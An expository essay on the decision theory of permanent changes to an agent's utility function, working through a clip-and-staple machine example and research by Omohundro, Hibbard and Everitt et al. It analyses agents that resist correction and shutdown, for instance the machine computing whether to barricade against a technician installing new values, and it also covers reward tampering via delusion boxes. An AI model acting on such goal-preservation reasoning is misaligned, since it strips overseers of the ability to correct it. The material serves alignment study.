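# How an agent should evaluate a permanent change to its own utility function

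## The choice and the terms needed to describe it

Gandhi's pill is a thought experiment about an agent that can foresee a change in its own values. Someone offers Gandhi, who abhors murder, a pill that he knows would make him want to kill people. In the entry *preference stability* on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and artificial intelligence, Gandhi reasons that if he takes the pill, he will want to murder people and will therefore do it. More people will then die than if he had refused. By his current values that is bad, so he refuses.

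Gandhi uses his current values to judge what would happen if he took the pill. He might be content afterward, even grateful, but that doesn't affect his decision.

Gandhi's case is easy, though, because the new value is monstrous, he can refuse the pill, and the pill offers him nothing else he wants. Without those features, it is much less clear how an agent should evaluate an upcoming permanent change to its values. This question belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and preferences.

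The agent may also have no choice about the change. In the forum thread *Delayed Gratification vs. a Time-Dependent Utility Function*, a commenter describes a case in which he will sneak into the reader's house tonight and rewire the reader's brain for mass murder. The reader cannot refuse, but he can still warn somebody today, or buy knives while he looks sane to make the murders easier for his later self. The commenter thinks the reader should obviously warn somebody. He was replying to a person who had asked whether the utility function at the time of the choice has "some sort of preferred status in the calculation", a question that is harder to settle than this example suggests.

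### Utility, policy and discounting

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, so that the agent prefers the option with the higher expected number. If mine gives tea 3 and coffee 2, I prefer tea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, decision theorists now typically read the numbers as a measure of preference, and a person can prefer giving money to charity over spending it on dinners. The numbers therefore need not represent pleasure or self-interest. Gandhi's utility function gives low numbers to outcomes that contain murders.

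Agents rarely know which outcome they will get, hence the word "expected". The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the act leads to it:

EU(A) = Σ P(o, given A) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

In the encyclopedia's example, a walker decides whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but carrying the umbrella has utility 5, being wet has 0, and being dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella.

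A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation it may meet. With the utilities just given, the walker's best policy is to take the umbrella when the chance of rain is above one half and leave it when the chance is below. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) define a policy more exactly as a function from the agent's whole history of actions and observations to its next action. On that definition, a policy already covers how the agent will respond to whatever it learns.

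A choice can have consequences over many days, and an agent may care less about the later ones. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of a consequence once for each period of delay. If γ is 0.9 and each period is a day, a pleasure worth 10 today counts for 9 if it comes tomorrow and 8.1 the day after. An agent is more patient the closer its γ is to 1, and with γ near 0 it gives almost no weight to the future.

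Here u is the agent's current utility function and v is the one it would have after the change. A permanent change replaces u with v, with no expectation that u will be restored. Gandhi's pill causes such a change if it has no antidote. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, each action combines what the agent does in the world with its choice of utility function for the next step. An agent that doesn't change its utility function chooses the same one at every step. The model covers only changes that the agent makes to itself, so it doesn't cover the intruder's plan for tonight.

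### What is not a change of values

People say they have "changed their minds" both when they have learned a fact and when they have come to want something else. In the umbrella example, suppose the forecast improves and the chance of rain drops from 0.6 to 0.3. Leaving the umbrella at home now has an expected utility of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7, compared with 5 for taking it, so the walker leaves it. She acts differently because she has updated her beliefs, but her utility function is the same.

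The walker's choice can also change while the chance of rain stays at 0.6, if her utilities change. In the encyclopedia's second version of the example, being dry but burdened has utility 4, being wet has 2, and being dry with free hands has 8. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she again leaves it at home, though she has learned nothing new about the weather. She ranks the three outcomes in the same order as before, but their relative spacing has changed. Carrying the umbrella used to be halfway between the worst outcome and the best, and is now a third of the way up.

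In both cases, an onlooker would see a woman without an umbrella. When the forecast goes back to 0.6, the walker who had only learned something carries her umbrella again, but the walker whose values changed does not, because she now carries it only if the chance of rain is above two thirds.

The philosopher L. A. Paul has drawn a similar distinction between kinds of experience. The blog post *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014) explains that a *personally transformative* experience need not teach a person anything new, and that it matters to decision theory because it leads her to change her utility function. The post's examples are emigration and parenthood. Moving abroad may change what someone values over years, while holding a first child may do so at once. One experience can both teach a person something and change her values. A new parent learns about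 infants and also comes to care about different things, but only the change in what she cares about is a change from u to v.

An agent can also change its means without changing its utility function. A cook who buys a sharper knife works differently but still wants the same dinner. Software that rewrites itself to run faster may likewise keep its goal, and so does a program that learns from experience. Everitt and colleagues note that standard learning algorithms still follow a single policy, as they define the term, even though their response to a given state keeps evolving.

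An observer cannot always tell from behaviour alone which sort of change has happened. Everitt and colleagues also point out that, in the ordinary case where an agent cannot modify itself, every policy is the best policy for some utility function, even if it is a contrived one that assigns maximum utility whenever the latest action was the one the policy prescribes. An observer could therefore describe the cook's new knife as a new set of values. The agent in the thought experiments does not have this problem, because the pill's effect is part of the setup.

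Finally, a passing mood changes what a person wants, but only for a while. Someone who comes home hungry and furious may want to quit his job for an hour. If he expects the mood to lift, he can wait, or give his phone to a friend so that he can't act on it. Similarly, if a pill would make Gandhi murderous until morning, he could have himself locked in for the night. If the change were permanent, he would have to stay locked up for the rest of his life.

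### The clip-and-staple machine

A less dramatic example lets us measure how large a change is. A machine gets 100 units of wire a day and makes each unit into one clip or one staple, with a limit of 10 staples a day. Utility function u gives 1 point per clip and nothing for staples, while v gives 1 point per clip and 5 points per staple.

If the machine keeps u, it makes 100 clips a day and no staples. If v replaces u, each unit of wire earns 5 points as a staple and 1 as a clip, so the machine makes as many staples as it can.

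| | Clips a day | Staples a day | Daily score by u | Daily score by v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine keeps u | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| v replaces u | 90 | 10 | 90 | 140 |

Here the new goal is added to the old one, and a clip loses none of its value. The goals still conflict, because wire used for staples cannot be used for clips. Omohundro (2013) describes a similar case in *Rational agents have universal drives*, where a chess robot resists an attempt to alter its utility function so that it also plays checkers, because it would then play less chess.

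Nothing in the example makes wanting clips better than wanting staples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision Theory* describes decision theory as a minimal account of rationality that leaves aside which desires are appropriate. If the change is a mistake, the reason must be something other than the worthlessness of staples.

The 140 in the last column can't be compared directly with the 100 that u gives to the machine's present output, so it doesn't follow that the machine would be better off by 40. Multiplying every number in a utility function by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the agent's choices unchanged. If we divide v by ten, the two futures score 10 and 14, and a machine with v still makes ten staples a day, but the 14 is now less than u's 100. Only numbers in the same column can be compared without a further assumption, such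 as that a clip is worth the same amount under u as under v. The same difficulty arises between two people. According to the encyclopedia's entry on expected utility, if utility measures preference, there is no clear way to say that 10 for Alice equals 10 for Bob.

The rule "choose the act with the highest expected utility" gives opposite answers under u and v, and it doesn't specify which the machine should use. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* makes the general point that standard decision theory offers no advice about which utilities to use when an agent knows its utilities will change. According to the post, this is a problem for anyone who wants to *justify* a choice by pointing to the utilities behind it, but not for theorists who ask only that an agent's preferences be consistent with one another.

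### Two ways of pricing the change

If the machine judges the change by its current utility function, u, it still has to work out how much it would lose. Gandhi only needed to know that the change would make things worse, because it offered him no benefit to weigh against the deaths. The machine, however, might be offered a single delivery of 500 finished clips in exchange for accepting v. Whether it should accept depends on how the loss is spread over time.

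The change may be a lasting shift, meaning that the agent's acting on v instead of u changes the probabilities of outcomes in every later period. The machine makes 10 fewer clips every day, starting tomorrow, for as long as it runs. In a plain count of clips, the losses cancel out the crate after fifty days and keep growing after that. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, describes self-modification this way. He argues that a system that rewrites its own software "will change the entire future", and that if the rewriting subtly alters its goals, it may behave very badly throughout that future from its current perspective.

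The change may instead be a finite disruption, a loss confined to a limited period, after which outcomes are as likely as before. Suppose the factory's owner needs 100 clips a day from any source and will cover any shortfall by bringing in a second machine, which takes two days to set up. If u counts every clip the factory makes, the change reduces output by 10 clips on each of those two days. From the third day on, the factory makes as many clips as it would have made anyway. The total loss is 20 clips, so an offer of a crate of 500 more than makes up for it.

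The machine has the same u and the same v in both stories, and the change is permanent in both. The world around the machine differs, in particular in whether anything replaces the work the machine no longer does. Discounting is a separate matter. An agent that gives less and less weight to later days may assign a finite total to the loss even though clips go missing every day without end.

### The positions in outline

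Present-value evaluation judges all later outcomes by u, including those that come after the change. By that standard, the machine's output falls from 100 to 90, which gives it a reason to keep its current goal. Someone who accepts this standard can still treat the loss as fixed and finite, so that a large enough benefit would outweigh it. Later-value evaluation judges each outcome by the utility function the agent will have when it occurs. On the scale in the table, this favours the change by 140 to 100. Mixed views give weight to both present and later values.

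Another reply is that rationality does not forbid an agent to abandon a goal, so the machine could give up u without any error of reasoning. One can also leave the machine's standard of judgement alone and compensate it for the change. Ten extra units of wire a day would be enough here. A machine with v has already reached its limit on staples, so it would turn the extra wire into clips, and both futures would then score 100 under u.

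## Judging the change by present values

An agent that uses present-value evaluation treats its own later behaviour as one more thing to predict. It works out what it would do under v, what the world would be like as a result, and how good that world is according to u. Then it does the same for the future in which it keeps u. The loss from the change is the difference between the two scores:

L = E[u, if the agent acts on u] − E[u, if the agent acts on v]

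E is the expected value, as before. Both terms contain u, so the agent never has to compare numbers from two different utility functions. In the clip-and-staple example, staples have no value in this comparison, however much the machine would value them after the change.

If the change takes effect tomorrow and γ is 0.9, the machine's daily loss of 10 clips adds up to 10 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 90 clips. If γ is 0.99, the total is 990. So if a supplier offers 500 finished clips today in exchange for accepting v, the machine should take the offer if its γ is 0.9 and refuse it if its γ is 0.99. It would break even at a γ of about 0.98.

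When future utility is discounted, the later a change takes effect, the less it can affect the total. Everitt and colleagues use a model in which each step has a utility between 0 and 1, so a whole future is worth at most 1/(1 − γ), and events from step t onward can change the total by at most γ^(t−1)/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.9, a whole future is worth at most 10, and a change that takes effect at the eleventh step can reduce the total by at most about 3.5.

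L is never negative if two conditions hold. First, while the agent has u, it finds the policy that scores highest by u. Second, the world responds only to what the agent does, not to which utility function it has. The agent could then do anything under u that it would do under v, so the policy it chooses under u scores at least as high by u as the one it would follow under v.

The supplier's offer violates the second condition, because he pays for the change itself and the machine can't get the crate by acting as if it had v. The agent then has to weigh the payment against L. Without a payment or something like it, the agent gains nothing from the change as judged by u, and at best L is zero.

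### From a prediction about machines to a proof

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) used this reasoning to predict that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions, whatever goals their designers had given them. He called this a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it.

In his talk on the paper, Omohundro reaches the conclusion by starting from self-improvement. A system that can rewrite its software expects its later versions to do the same. For those rewrites to serve its present goals, it needs to know exactly what those goals are. It also has a reason to make them consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and pay for every leg. An agent avoids this waste by behaving as if it maximised the expected value of some utility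 function. Once the function is explicit, the agent has reason to guard it, since the way to get the most utility is to "maximize your utility, not some other utility". His example is an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist persuades it to adopt the goal of burning them. The agent would then work against its old goal, which is worse than neglecting it.

The argument is strong because any rewrite has lasting effects. An improvement in efficiency, as Omohundro points out, uses resources once and benefits the system for the rest of its life, and a change of goals lasts just as long.

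Omohundro argues informally, and he allows for exceptions, among them cases where an agent gains in a conflict by committing itself to new preferences. To see whether the conclusion follows strictly, one needs a more exact description of the agent. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, had already given one. A Gödel machine is a design for a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It starts with some ordinary method for solving problems and a second routine that searches for proofs. The proof searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the starting program and the utility function. It looks for a proof of this inequality:

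u[switch to the new program now] > u[keep the present program and go on searching]

When the machine finds a proof of the inequality, it makes the switch. The right-hand side includes every better rewrite that the machine might find later if it waited, so the proof shows that switching now is worth more than waiting. Schmidhuber calls the switch "globally optimal" for this reason. The result assumes that the axioms are consistent.

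Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can rewrite its own code, including its utility function, but it judges each rewrite by the utility function it has at the time. Schmidhuber argues that it couldn't switch to a bogus utility function with huge rewards in the near future, because it would first have to prove that the switch is useful according to its present one. The machine also can't lose its goal in two stages, through a harmless-looking rewrite that opens the way to a harmful one, because the first rewrite has to be worth making given all the later ones it leads to.

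A Gödel machine keeps its goal partly because it makes only those changes it can prove are improvements. It would keep u even if switching to v would serve u better but it couldn't prove this. It may still give up much of its intelligence. Schmidhuber notes that in an environment where the best course is to repeat one simple rewarding action forever, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

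Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, did without the proof searcher. He had given examples of agents that wouldn't choose to deceive their own senses, and he wanted to know whether such an agent might rewrite its utility function and then start deceiving itself. At each step his agent chooses an action together with the policy that will make the next choice. It rates a policy as follows:

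value of a policy = u now + γ × expected value of the policy that takes over at the next step

Hibbard's Proposition 4 is that the agent never switches to a different policy, assuming that the discount factor is constant, the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program, and the agent changes policy only for a strict improvement.

He proves it by contradiction. Suppose that, at some point, handing over to another policy were strictly better than keeping the present one. Then the other policy must do strictly better after some observation. Both policies get the same utility at that moment, so the advantage must come from what the other policy chooses next. But the present policy, by definition, chooses the best available action and successor in every situation, so the other policy can't do better, which contradicts the assumption.

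The proposition doesn't prevent the agent from learning. Hibbard explains that the agent can't determine in advance whether a new way of predicting the world is more accurate, because it would have to rate it using its current predictions. It learns to predict better by looking back over its record instead. The proposition covers changes to the utility function or discount factor, which the agent judges by the future it expects them to produce.

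### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

Hibbard's agent judges the future by u and foresees what its successor will do. Everitt and colleagues asked what would happen to an agent that lacked one of these features.

In the first of two models, every action includes the choice of a policy for the next step, picked from a list of named policies such as computer programs. In the second, the model described earlier, every action includes the choice of the next utility function, and the agent then follows whatever policy is best by that function. In both models the agent can make any modification it likes at any time. No real agent has so much freedom, but if an agent with unlimited opportunities to modify itself declines to do so harmfully, one with fewer opportunities should be safe as well.

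The agents differ in how they rate a plan. A *hedonistic* agent scores each later step by the utility function it will have at that step, which is later-value evaluation. An *ignorant* agent scores every step by its present utility function and assumes it will keep following its present policy. A *realistic* agent also scores every step by its present utility function, but it predicts its later actions from the policy it will have by then.

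Applied to the clip-and-staple machine, the three methods give three different answers:

| Agent | Scores later days by | Predicts later acts from | Value per day of keeping u | Value per day of adopting v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the function it will have then | present or later policy, with the same outcome | 100 | 140 |
| Ignorant | u | its present policy | 100 | 100 |
| Realistic | u | the policy it will have then | 100 | 90 |

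The hedonistic machine adopts v, provided that a clip is worth the same under both functions, but it could score much higher with another function. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, one of the available utility functions gives everything the maximum utility of 1, so an agent that adopts it gets the highest possible score at every later step. With γ at 0.9, the agent's future is then worth 10, the maximum, compared with 6 under a function that gives it an average of 0.6 a step. Everitt and colleagues prove that adopting the constant function is always an optimal plan for a hedonistic agent, even if the agent correctly foresees how its behaviour will change.

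The paper's example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. The designer wants the agent to look for good moves, but it finds a bug that lets it type a command setting its utility function to 1 for every outcome. After that, it has no reason to play chess. In the worst case, the agent then cares only about surviving and keeping anyone from restoring the old function, which could make it hard to stop. Alternatively, it might not care whether anyone shuts it down. The paper leaves open which would happen under what conditions.

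The ignorant agent is indifferent to changing its utility function. The ignorant machine, for example, expects to make 100 clips a day whether or not it installs v. It may then change its goal by accident, much as a Mars rover might drive into a rock and damage its own computer. According to Everitt and colleagues, designers tend to produce ignorant agents when they assume that an agent's actions can affect only the world outside it. But an agent could have an accurate picture of how it works and still be ignorant in their sense, if it didn't use that picture to rate plans.

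Only the realistic agent calculates a loss of 10 clips a day. In the chess example, it would predict that a later self with a constant utility function would value a losing move as much as a winning one, so it would not use the command.

### Why a realistic agent makes no harmful change

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by its original utility function. They concede that it is "nearly tautological" that such an agent does well by that function, since it maximises that function. The harder part is to show that the agent won't make a harmful change when options tie or in some rare circumstance.

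The proof first shows that an agent gains nothing from being able to rewrite itself, for the same reason that L can't be negative. The proof assumes that utility and the environment's responses depend only on what the agent does in the world, and an agent that never modified itself could do all the same things. So at least one plan without self-modification is as good as any other plan.

The second part goes forward one step at a time. Suppose that the agent has acted optimally up to today and is choosing the policy for tomorrow. One candidate behaves perfectly except that it makes ten staples when a certain red lamp comes on. The machine thinks the lamp has a one in a thousand chance of coming on tomorrow, so if it picks this candidate, it expects to lose a hundredth of a clip tomorrow, before discounting. It could avoid even this small loss by keeping its original policy, so an optimal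 agent won't choose the candidate. The argument works for any flaw that a possible observation could trigger, because the agent in the model gives every possible observation a probability above zero. The policy chosen for tomorrow is therefore also optimal, and the same reasoning applies the day after.

The guarantee covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to. For example, a successor might be disposed to act terribly if the machine sold its wire-cutter. If the machine never sells it, the flaw does no harm, so the proof doesn't rule it out.

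Everitt and colleagues present their theorem as an improvement on Hibbard's proposition. Hibbard assumed that the agent keeps its policy unless a change would bring a strict improvement. Under that rule, an agent that has no idea what a change would do also never modifies itself, because it rates every change as equal to no change. The proposition therefore doesn't distinguish this agent from one that understands the effects of a change. The later theorem lets the agent break ties in any way, and a realistic agent still makes no change that is harmful as judged by u.

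### What the agent must be like

The result depends on the agent judging by its present utility function, and the theorem doesn't show that it should. Everitt and colleagues measure all three agents' performance by the original function, which they assume captures what the designers want. The hedonistic agent fails by that measure, although it does as well as any agent could by the functions it will have later. One can accept the whole proof and still think that later values should count, or that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

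One argument for using u doesn't depend on what designers want. When the agent makes the choice, u describes all the preferences it has. To choose by v now, it would need a present preference for doing so. This gives the utility function at the time of the choice the preferred status that the forum discussion asked about. But the argument shows only that the agent chooses by its present preferences, and leaves open what those preferences are about. A person may now want her future wishes to come true, whatever they turn out to be, in which case her present values already give weight to her later ones.

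The argument that an agent will preserve its utility function holds only if that function doesn't itself favour the change. Omohundro gives an artificial counterexample in which an agent wants to maximise the time during which its stored utility function has the value zero. The best way to do that is to rewrite the stored function. Everitt and colleagues exclude such cases by definition, since utility in their model can't depend on which function the agent has. The agent therefore gets no penalty for modifying itself. It doesn't need one, and it can still make useful changes, such as one that lets it compute the same actions faster. Omohundro doubts that a built-in aversion to self-modification would work anyway, because a system that felt nauseous at the thought of changing its code might build another system to do the modified computations.

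The agent must also foresee how the change will affect its behaviour. In both models it knows exactly which policy or utility function each action will install. Everitt and colleagues say that a better theory would let the agent learn this from experience. An agent that predicts its later behaviour badly, or that doesn't always find its best policy, can overestimate or underestimate L.

The same requirement that the world respond only to the agent's actions means that no observation in the model can depend on the agent's modifications, so nobody can offer the agent anything for adopting v. The theorem therefore shows that the machine wouldn't adopt v for nothing if doing so would result in fewer clips, but it doesn't show that the machine should refuse the 500 clips.

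The loss formula also applies when someone else makes the change, and it limits how hard the agent should resist. Suppose a technician will install v tonight, and the machine, with γ at 0.9, values the loss at 90 clips. A barricade with a 50% chance of stopping him is worth 45 clips to the machine. If the barricade would use wire that could make 60 clips, the machine should let him in rather than build it.

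A more patient machine would build the barricade, and its owner may regret that. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist if its designers give it the wrong utility function and later try to correct it. They see a similar problem with agents meant to learn their values gradually. If learning works by altering the initial utility function, a realistic agent will prefer to modify itself so that it stops learning. It may also stop exploring its surroundings if exploration lowers the utility it expects. In each case the agent chooses correctly as judged by u, but its designers would have preferred it to follow u less closely.

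### Changes that cost nothing

If u and v lead to the same actions, both terms of the formula are equal and L is zero. For example, if v gives 1 point per clip and half a point per staple, the machine still does best by turning all its wire into clips, so it makes 100 clips a day under either function. It therefore has no reason to resist or seek the change, and the offer of one extra clip would be enough to make it agree.

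L can be zero even if the change alters the agent's actions, as long as u ranks the old and new actions equally. Suppose v adds a preference for blue clips, and painting them takes no extra wire or time. The machine will fill the factory with blue clips after the change, but u counts clips of any colour, so L is still zero. An agent that judges by present values objects to new values only to the extent that they lead to outcomes that are worse by its present ones.

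A change that seems harmless may still cause a loss in some situations the agent could meet. Suppose the factory might one day get a tool that makes three staples from one unit of wire. Under the function with half a point per staple, that unit would then earn 1.5 points as staples and 1 as a clip, so the machine would start making staples. If the machine thinks there is any chance of the tool arriving, the expected loss is already above zero, even though its output would stay the same until the tool came. The machine would therefore want more than a token payment, and the amount would depend on how likely the tool is and how soon it might arrive.

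### Tampering with inputs

An agent can also keep u permanently and still stop doing what u was meant to make it do. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues implies that the realistic chess agent won't alter its utility function, but, as they note, it doesn't imply that the agent will leave the chessboard program alone. If u is "get a high reward signal", the agent can reprogram the board to send a high reward after every move, which has high utility under u.

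Ring and Orseau studied this possibility with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace what it observes with anything it chooses. Hibbard presents their argument about an agent whose utility is the reward it observes. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists and works, and r its average reward without the box. Trying the box is worth at least P, because a working box can give the agent a reward of 1 all the time. Leaving it alone is worth at most r × P + (1 − P). If r is 0.6, trying the box is better when P is above about 0.71, and an agent that explores its surroundings can become as sure as it likes that the box is there. Hibbard notes that these arguments are not complete proofs.

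The usual remedy is to make utility depend on the world instead of on the signal. Omohundro compares two chess robots. One values a high number in its internal win counter, which it can raise without playing. The other values winning games, so it gains nothing from a false count. In Hibbard's version, the agent learns a model of its environment and computes utility from that model.

In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent scores a point whenever its last action matches the current state of a switch. If it watches the switch, it can predict the state correctly on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, so it averages 0.875 points. If it uses the delusion box, it can't see the switch, so it has to guess every time and averages 0.5. It therefore keeps its senses intact, for the same reason that the realistic agent keeps its goal. Hibbard shows this for two examples and doesn't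 claim a general proof. He adds that in a fully predictable world, an agent that had already learned an accurate model would gain nothing more by looking.

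## When a lasting change counts as a finite loss

When the discount factor γ is below 1, even a permanent change of values causes only a finite loss, which enough paperclips can outweigh. One might therefore treat such a change like a breakdown, as a loss worth accepting for any larger gain.

Nobody seems to have defended this view outright, so this section reconstructs it. The reconstruction can start from the limit that Everitt and colleagues place on the effect of everything from a given step onward. Some proposals already assume that the loss is finite. The forum post *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences*, for example, suggests changing an agent's utility function and compensating the agent, in utility, for any loss the change causes. No finite reward could do that if the loss were infinite.

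Comparing the change to a temporary breakdown strengthens the case. With γ at 0.99, making 10 fewer clips a day forever reduces the machine's utility by as much as making none for about ten and a half days. An agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to prefer one of two equal losses to the other. If it would accept an eleven-day breakdown in return for some benefit, it should accept v for the same benefit.

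### Ten clips a day against a month's stoppage

How widely this argument applies depends on γ. Suppose the machine must either accept v today and make 10 fewer clips a day from now on, or keep u but stand idle for 30 days, making 100 fewer clips a day during that time. Today's loss counts in full in both cases.

Let d be the daily loss from the lasting shift and S the total:

S = d + dγ + dγ² + …

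Multiplying by γ gives the same series without its first term. So S − γS = d, and

S = d/(1 − γ).

The stoppage costs D a day for k days and then nothing. If T is its total, multiplying by γ moves every term one day later, and subtracting leaves only the first day's loss and a term just past the end: T − γT = D − Dγ^k. So

T = D(1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ).

With d = 10, D = 100 and k = 30, the two formulas give these losses in clips. The last two columns show each loss as a fraction of the value of the machine's whole future under u, which is 100/(1 − γ).

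| γ | Lasting shift | Stoppage | Lasting shift, share of future | Stoppage, share of future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 958 | 10% | 96% |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 2,603 | 10% | 26% |
| 0.999 | 10,000 | 2,957 | 10% | 3% |
| 0.9999 | 100,000 | 2,996 | 10% | 0.3% |

The stoppage is worse when γ is 0.99, but the lasting shift is worse when γ is 0.999. The two losses are equal when γ^k = 1 − d/D. Here that means γ^30 = 0.9, or a γ of about 0.9965, at which the machine gives a clip 197 days away half the weight of a clip today. If its γ is higher than that, it should prefer the month-long stoppage.

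The share columns matter because a higher γ makes everything in the future worth more, including what the machine keeps. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, point out that losses at different values of γ are comparable only relative to the most an agent could get. By that measure, the lasting shift loses a tenth of the future's value at every γ. The stoppage's share falls as γ rises, because a month is a smaller part of a longer future.

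They also prove a more general result. If an agent's utility function is off by at most ε at each step, on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ) in total utility, as measured by the correct function. The maximum total is 1/(1 − γ), so the worst loss is a fraction 2ε of the maximum for any γ. With an error of 0.05, the agent can lose a tenth of the maximum, the same share the machine loses under v.

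A γ below 1 doesn't guarantee a finite total loss if the stakes grow. If the factory expands and the daily loss grows with it by a factor of μ each day, the total is d/(1 − γμ), which is finite only if γμ is below 1. With γ at 0.999, growth of 0.05% a day roughly doubles the total, to about 20,000 clips, and growth of 0.2% a day makes it infinite.

An agent with a high discount factor γ also cannot make the loss from the change small by lowering its γ, if it judges that step by its present γ, as the agent described by Hibbard does.

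### A chance of reversal

So far nothing has ever brought the loss to an end. Suppose instead that each day there is a chance r that somebody restores u. The machine loses clips on the nth day only if nobody has restored u by then, which has probability (1 − r)^(n−1). Each further day now reduces the weight of a loss by γ(1 − r) instead of γ, so the total is

d/(1 − γ(1 − r)).

With γ at 0.999 and r at 0.01, the expected loss from the lasting shift falls from 10,000 clips to about 910, which is less than the 2,957 still lost to the stoppage. A daily chance of only about 1 in 420 would make the two losses equal.

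A change that somebody may reverse is not strictly permanent. But the same formula applies if v stays forever and r is the daily chance that something else, such as the owner's second machine, starts to make up the shortfall. The world can then return to its old course even though the agent never changes back. The finite-disruption view is most convincing in this case because the loss does end.

The expected loss is sensitive, however, to doubt about whether the change can be reversed at all. Suppose the machine thinks there is a 10% chance that nobody will ever be able to restore u, and otherwise expects the 1% daily chance of restoration. Its expected loss is then 0.1 × 10,000 + 0.9 × 910, or about 1,819 clips, roughly twice the 910 it would expect to lose if it were sure that u could be restored.

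The chance of reversal may also shrink as people get used to the new arrangement, and then a loss can be certain to end and still have no finite expected total. Suppose the chance is 1/2 after the first day, 1/3 after the second, 1/4 after the third and so on. Somebody will eventually restore u with probability 1, but the expected daily losses are 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and so on, and without discounting their sum grows without limit. It reaches only about 75 clips after a thousand days, so the lack of a limit would hardly matter in a real factory.

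It also matters who brings about the recovery. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (Ryabko and Hutter, 2008) examines which environments let an agent recover from its early mistakes. Roughly, an environment is *recoverable* if the agent can still reach the best long-run average reward after any finite series of actions. Mistakes that rule this out are "traps". A stricter condition requires a quick recovery, so that an agent that acts badly for k steps and then learns to act well can catch up with one that acted well from the start, apart from a loss that becomes negligible relative to k. In one of the paper's examples, only the starting place gives a reward, and an agent that has moved n steps away needs n steps to return. It can recover, but not quickly enough to meet the stricter condition.

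*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) also relies on an assumption of recoverability to show that a learning agent's total shortfall, compared with the best informed policy, grows more slowly than time.

In these results the agent keeps pursuing the same reward, so it uses any way it finds to recover. The machine with v would not, even though its factory may be recoverable, since the wire and the tools for 100 clips a day are still there. Making its ten staples is the right choice according to v, and more information about the factory won't change that. A permanent change of values can therefore act as a trap in an environment that has no traps. Output will recover only if someone or something other than the machine restores it.

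### Horizons and quotas

A deadline, like discounting, can make the total finite. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats a fixed horizon as a special kind of discounting, in which the agent doesn't care what happens after some step m. If the machine counts every clip equally up to day m, it loses 10m clips from the lasting shift and 3,000 from the stoppage once m is at least 30. The losses are equal when m is 300. Over 1,000 days the loss from the shift is 10,000 clips, but if the offer of v comes with only ten days left, the loss is 100, so an agent near its deadline can lose little by giving up its values.

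A moving horizon gives a different result. If the machine always looks 50 days ahead, it estimates the total loss from v at 500 clips, whatever the day, so it would accept a crate of 600. After 60 days it will have lost the whole gain, and the losses will continue. A comment on Heinisch's *Universal agents and utility functions* makes the general point that an agent with a limited look-ahead and an unlimited life will make infinitely large mistakes. Heinisch discusses an agent that judges by later values and is offered maximal utility if it becomes a "Simpleton" that always takes the same action. Whether it accepts also depends heavily on how many steps remain.

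In *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, Hutter (2006) shows that a moving horizon can also make an agent change its mind. In his example, an agent can collect a single reward at any step k, and the reward is worth (k − 1)/k, which gives 0, 1/2, 2/3, and so on. If the agent looks two steps ahead, waiting one more step always seems better than collecting now, so at each step it plans to collect at the next one and never does.

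A horizon can lengthen without causing this problem. Hutter considers giving step k a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)), which makes an agent's effective look-ahead grow in proportion to its age while its plans stay consistent. He finds this plausible for people, who at k years old seldom plan for more than perhaps the next k years. With these weights, the machine's choice between the stoppage and the lasting shift depends on its age. A 30-day stoppage starting on day k takes up 30/(k + 30) of the remaining weight, while the lasting shift still reduces output by a tenth. The machine should therefore prefer the shift before day 270 and the stoppage afterward.

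The total can also be finite because the utility function has a ceiling. Suppose the owner needs one million clips and has no use for more. The machine fills the order in 10,000 days if it keeps u, in 10,030 if it stands idle for a month, and in 11,112 if it adopts v. If the owner doesn't mind the wait and the machine lasts long enough, the owner loses nothing in the end from either the shift or the stoppage. If the machine wears out after exactly 10,000 days, the shift leaves the owner 100,000 clips short and the stoppage 3,000. A ceiling limits the loss from a lasting shift, but the size of the loss within that limit depends on how long the machine lasts.

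### The long-run average

An agent that doesn't want to favour early days could judge a future by its average output per day, taken over longer and longer periods. After 1,000 days, the stoppage has reduced the machine's average by 3 clips a day, and after a million days by 0.003. This reduction shrinks to zero in the limit, while the lasting shift reduces the average by 10 clips a day over any period.

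*A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) explains that multiplying a discounted sum by 1 − γ turns it into a weighted average of the daily rewards, which should approach the ordinary average as γ approaches 1. The table follows that pattern, as the lasting shift's share stays at 10% and the stoppage's share shrinks toward zero.

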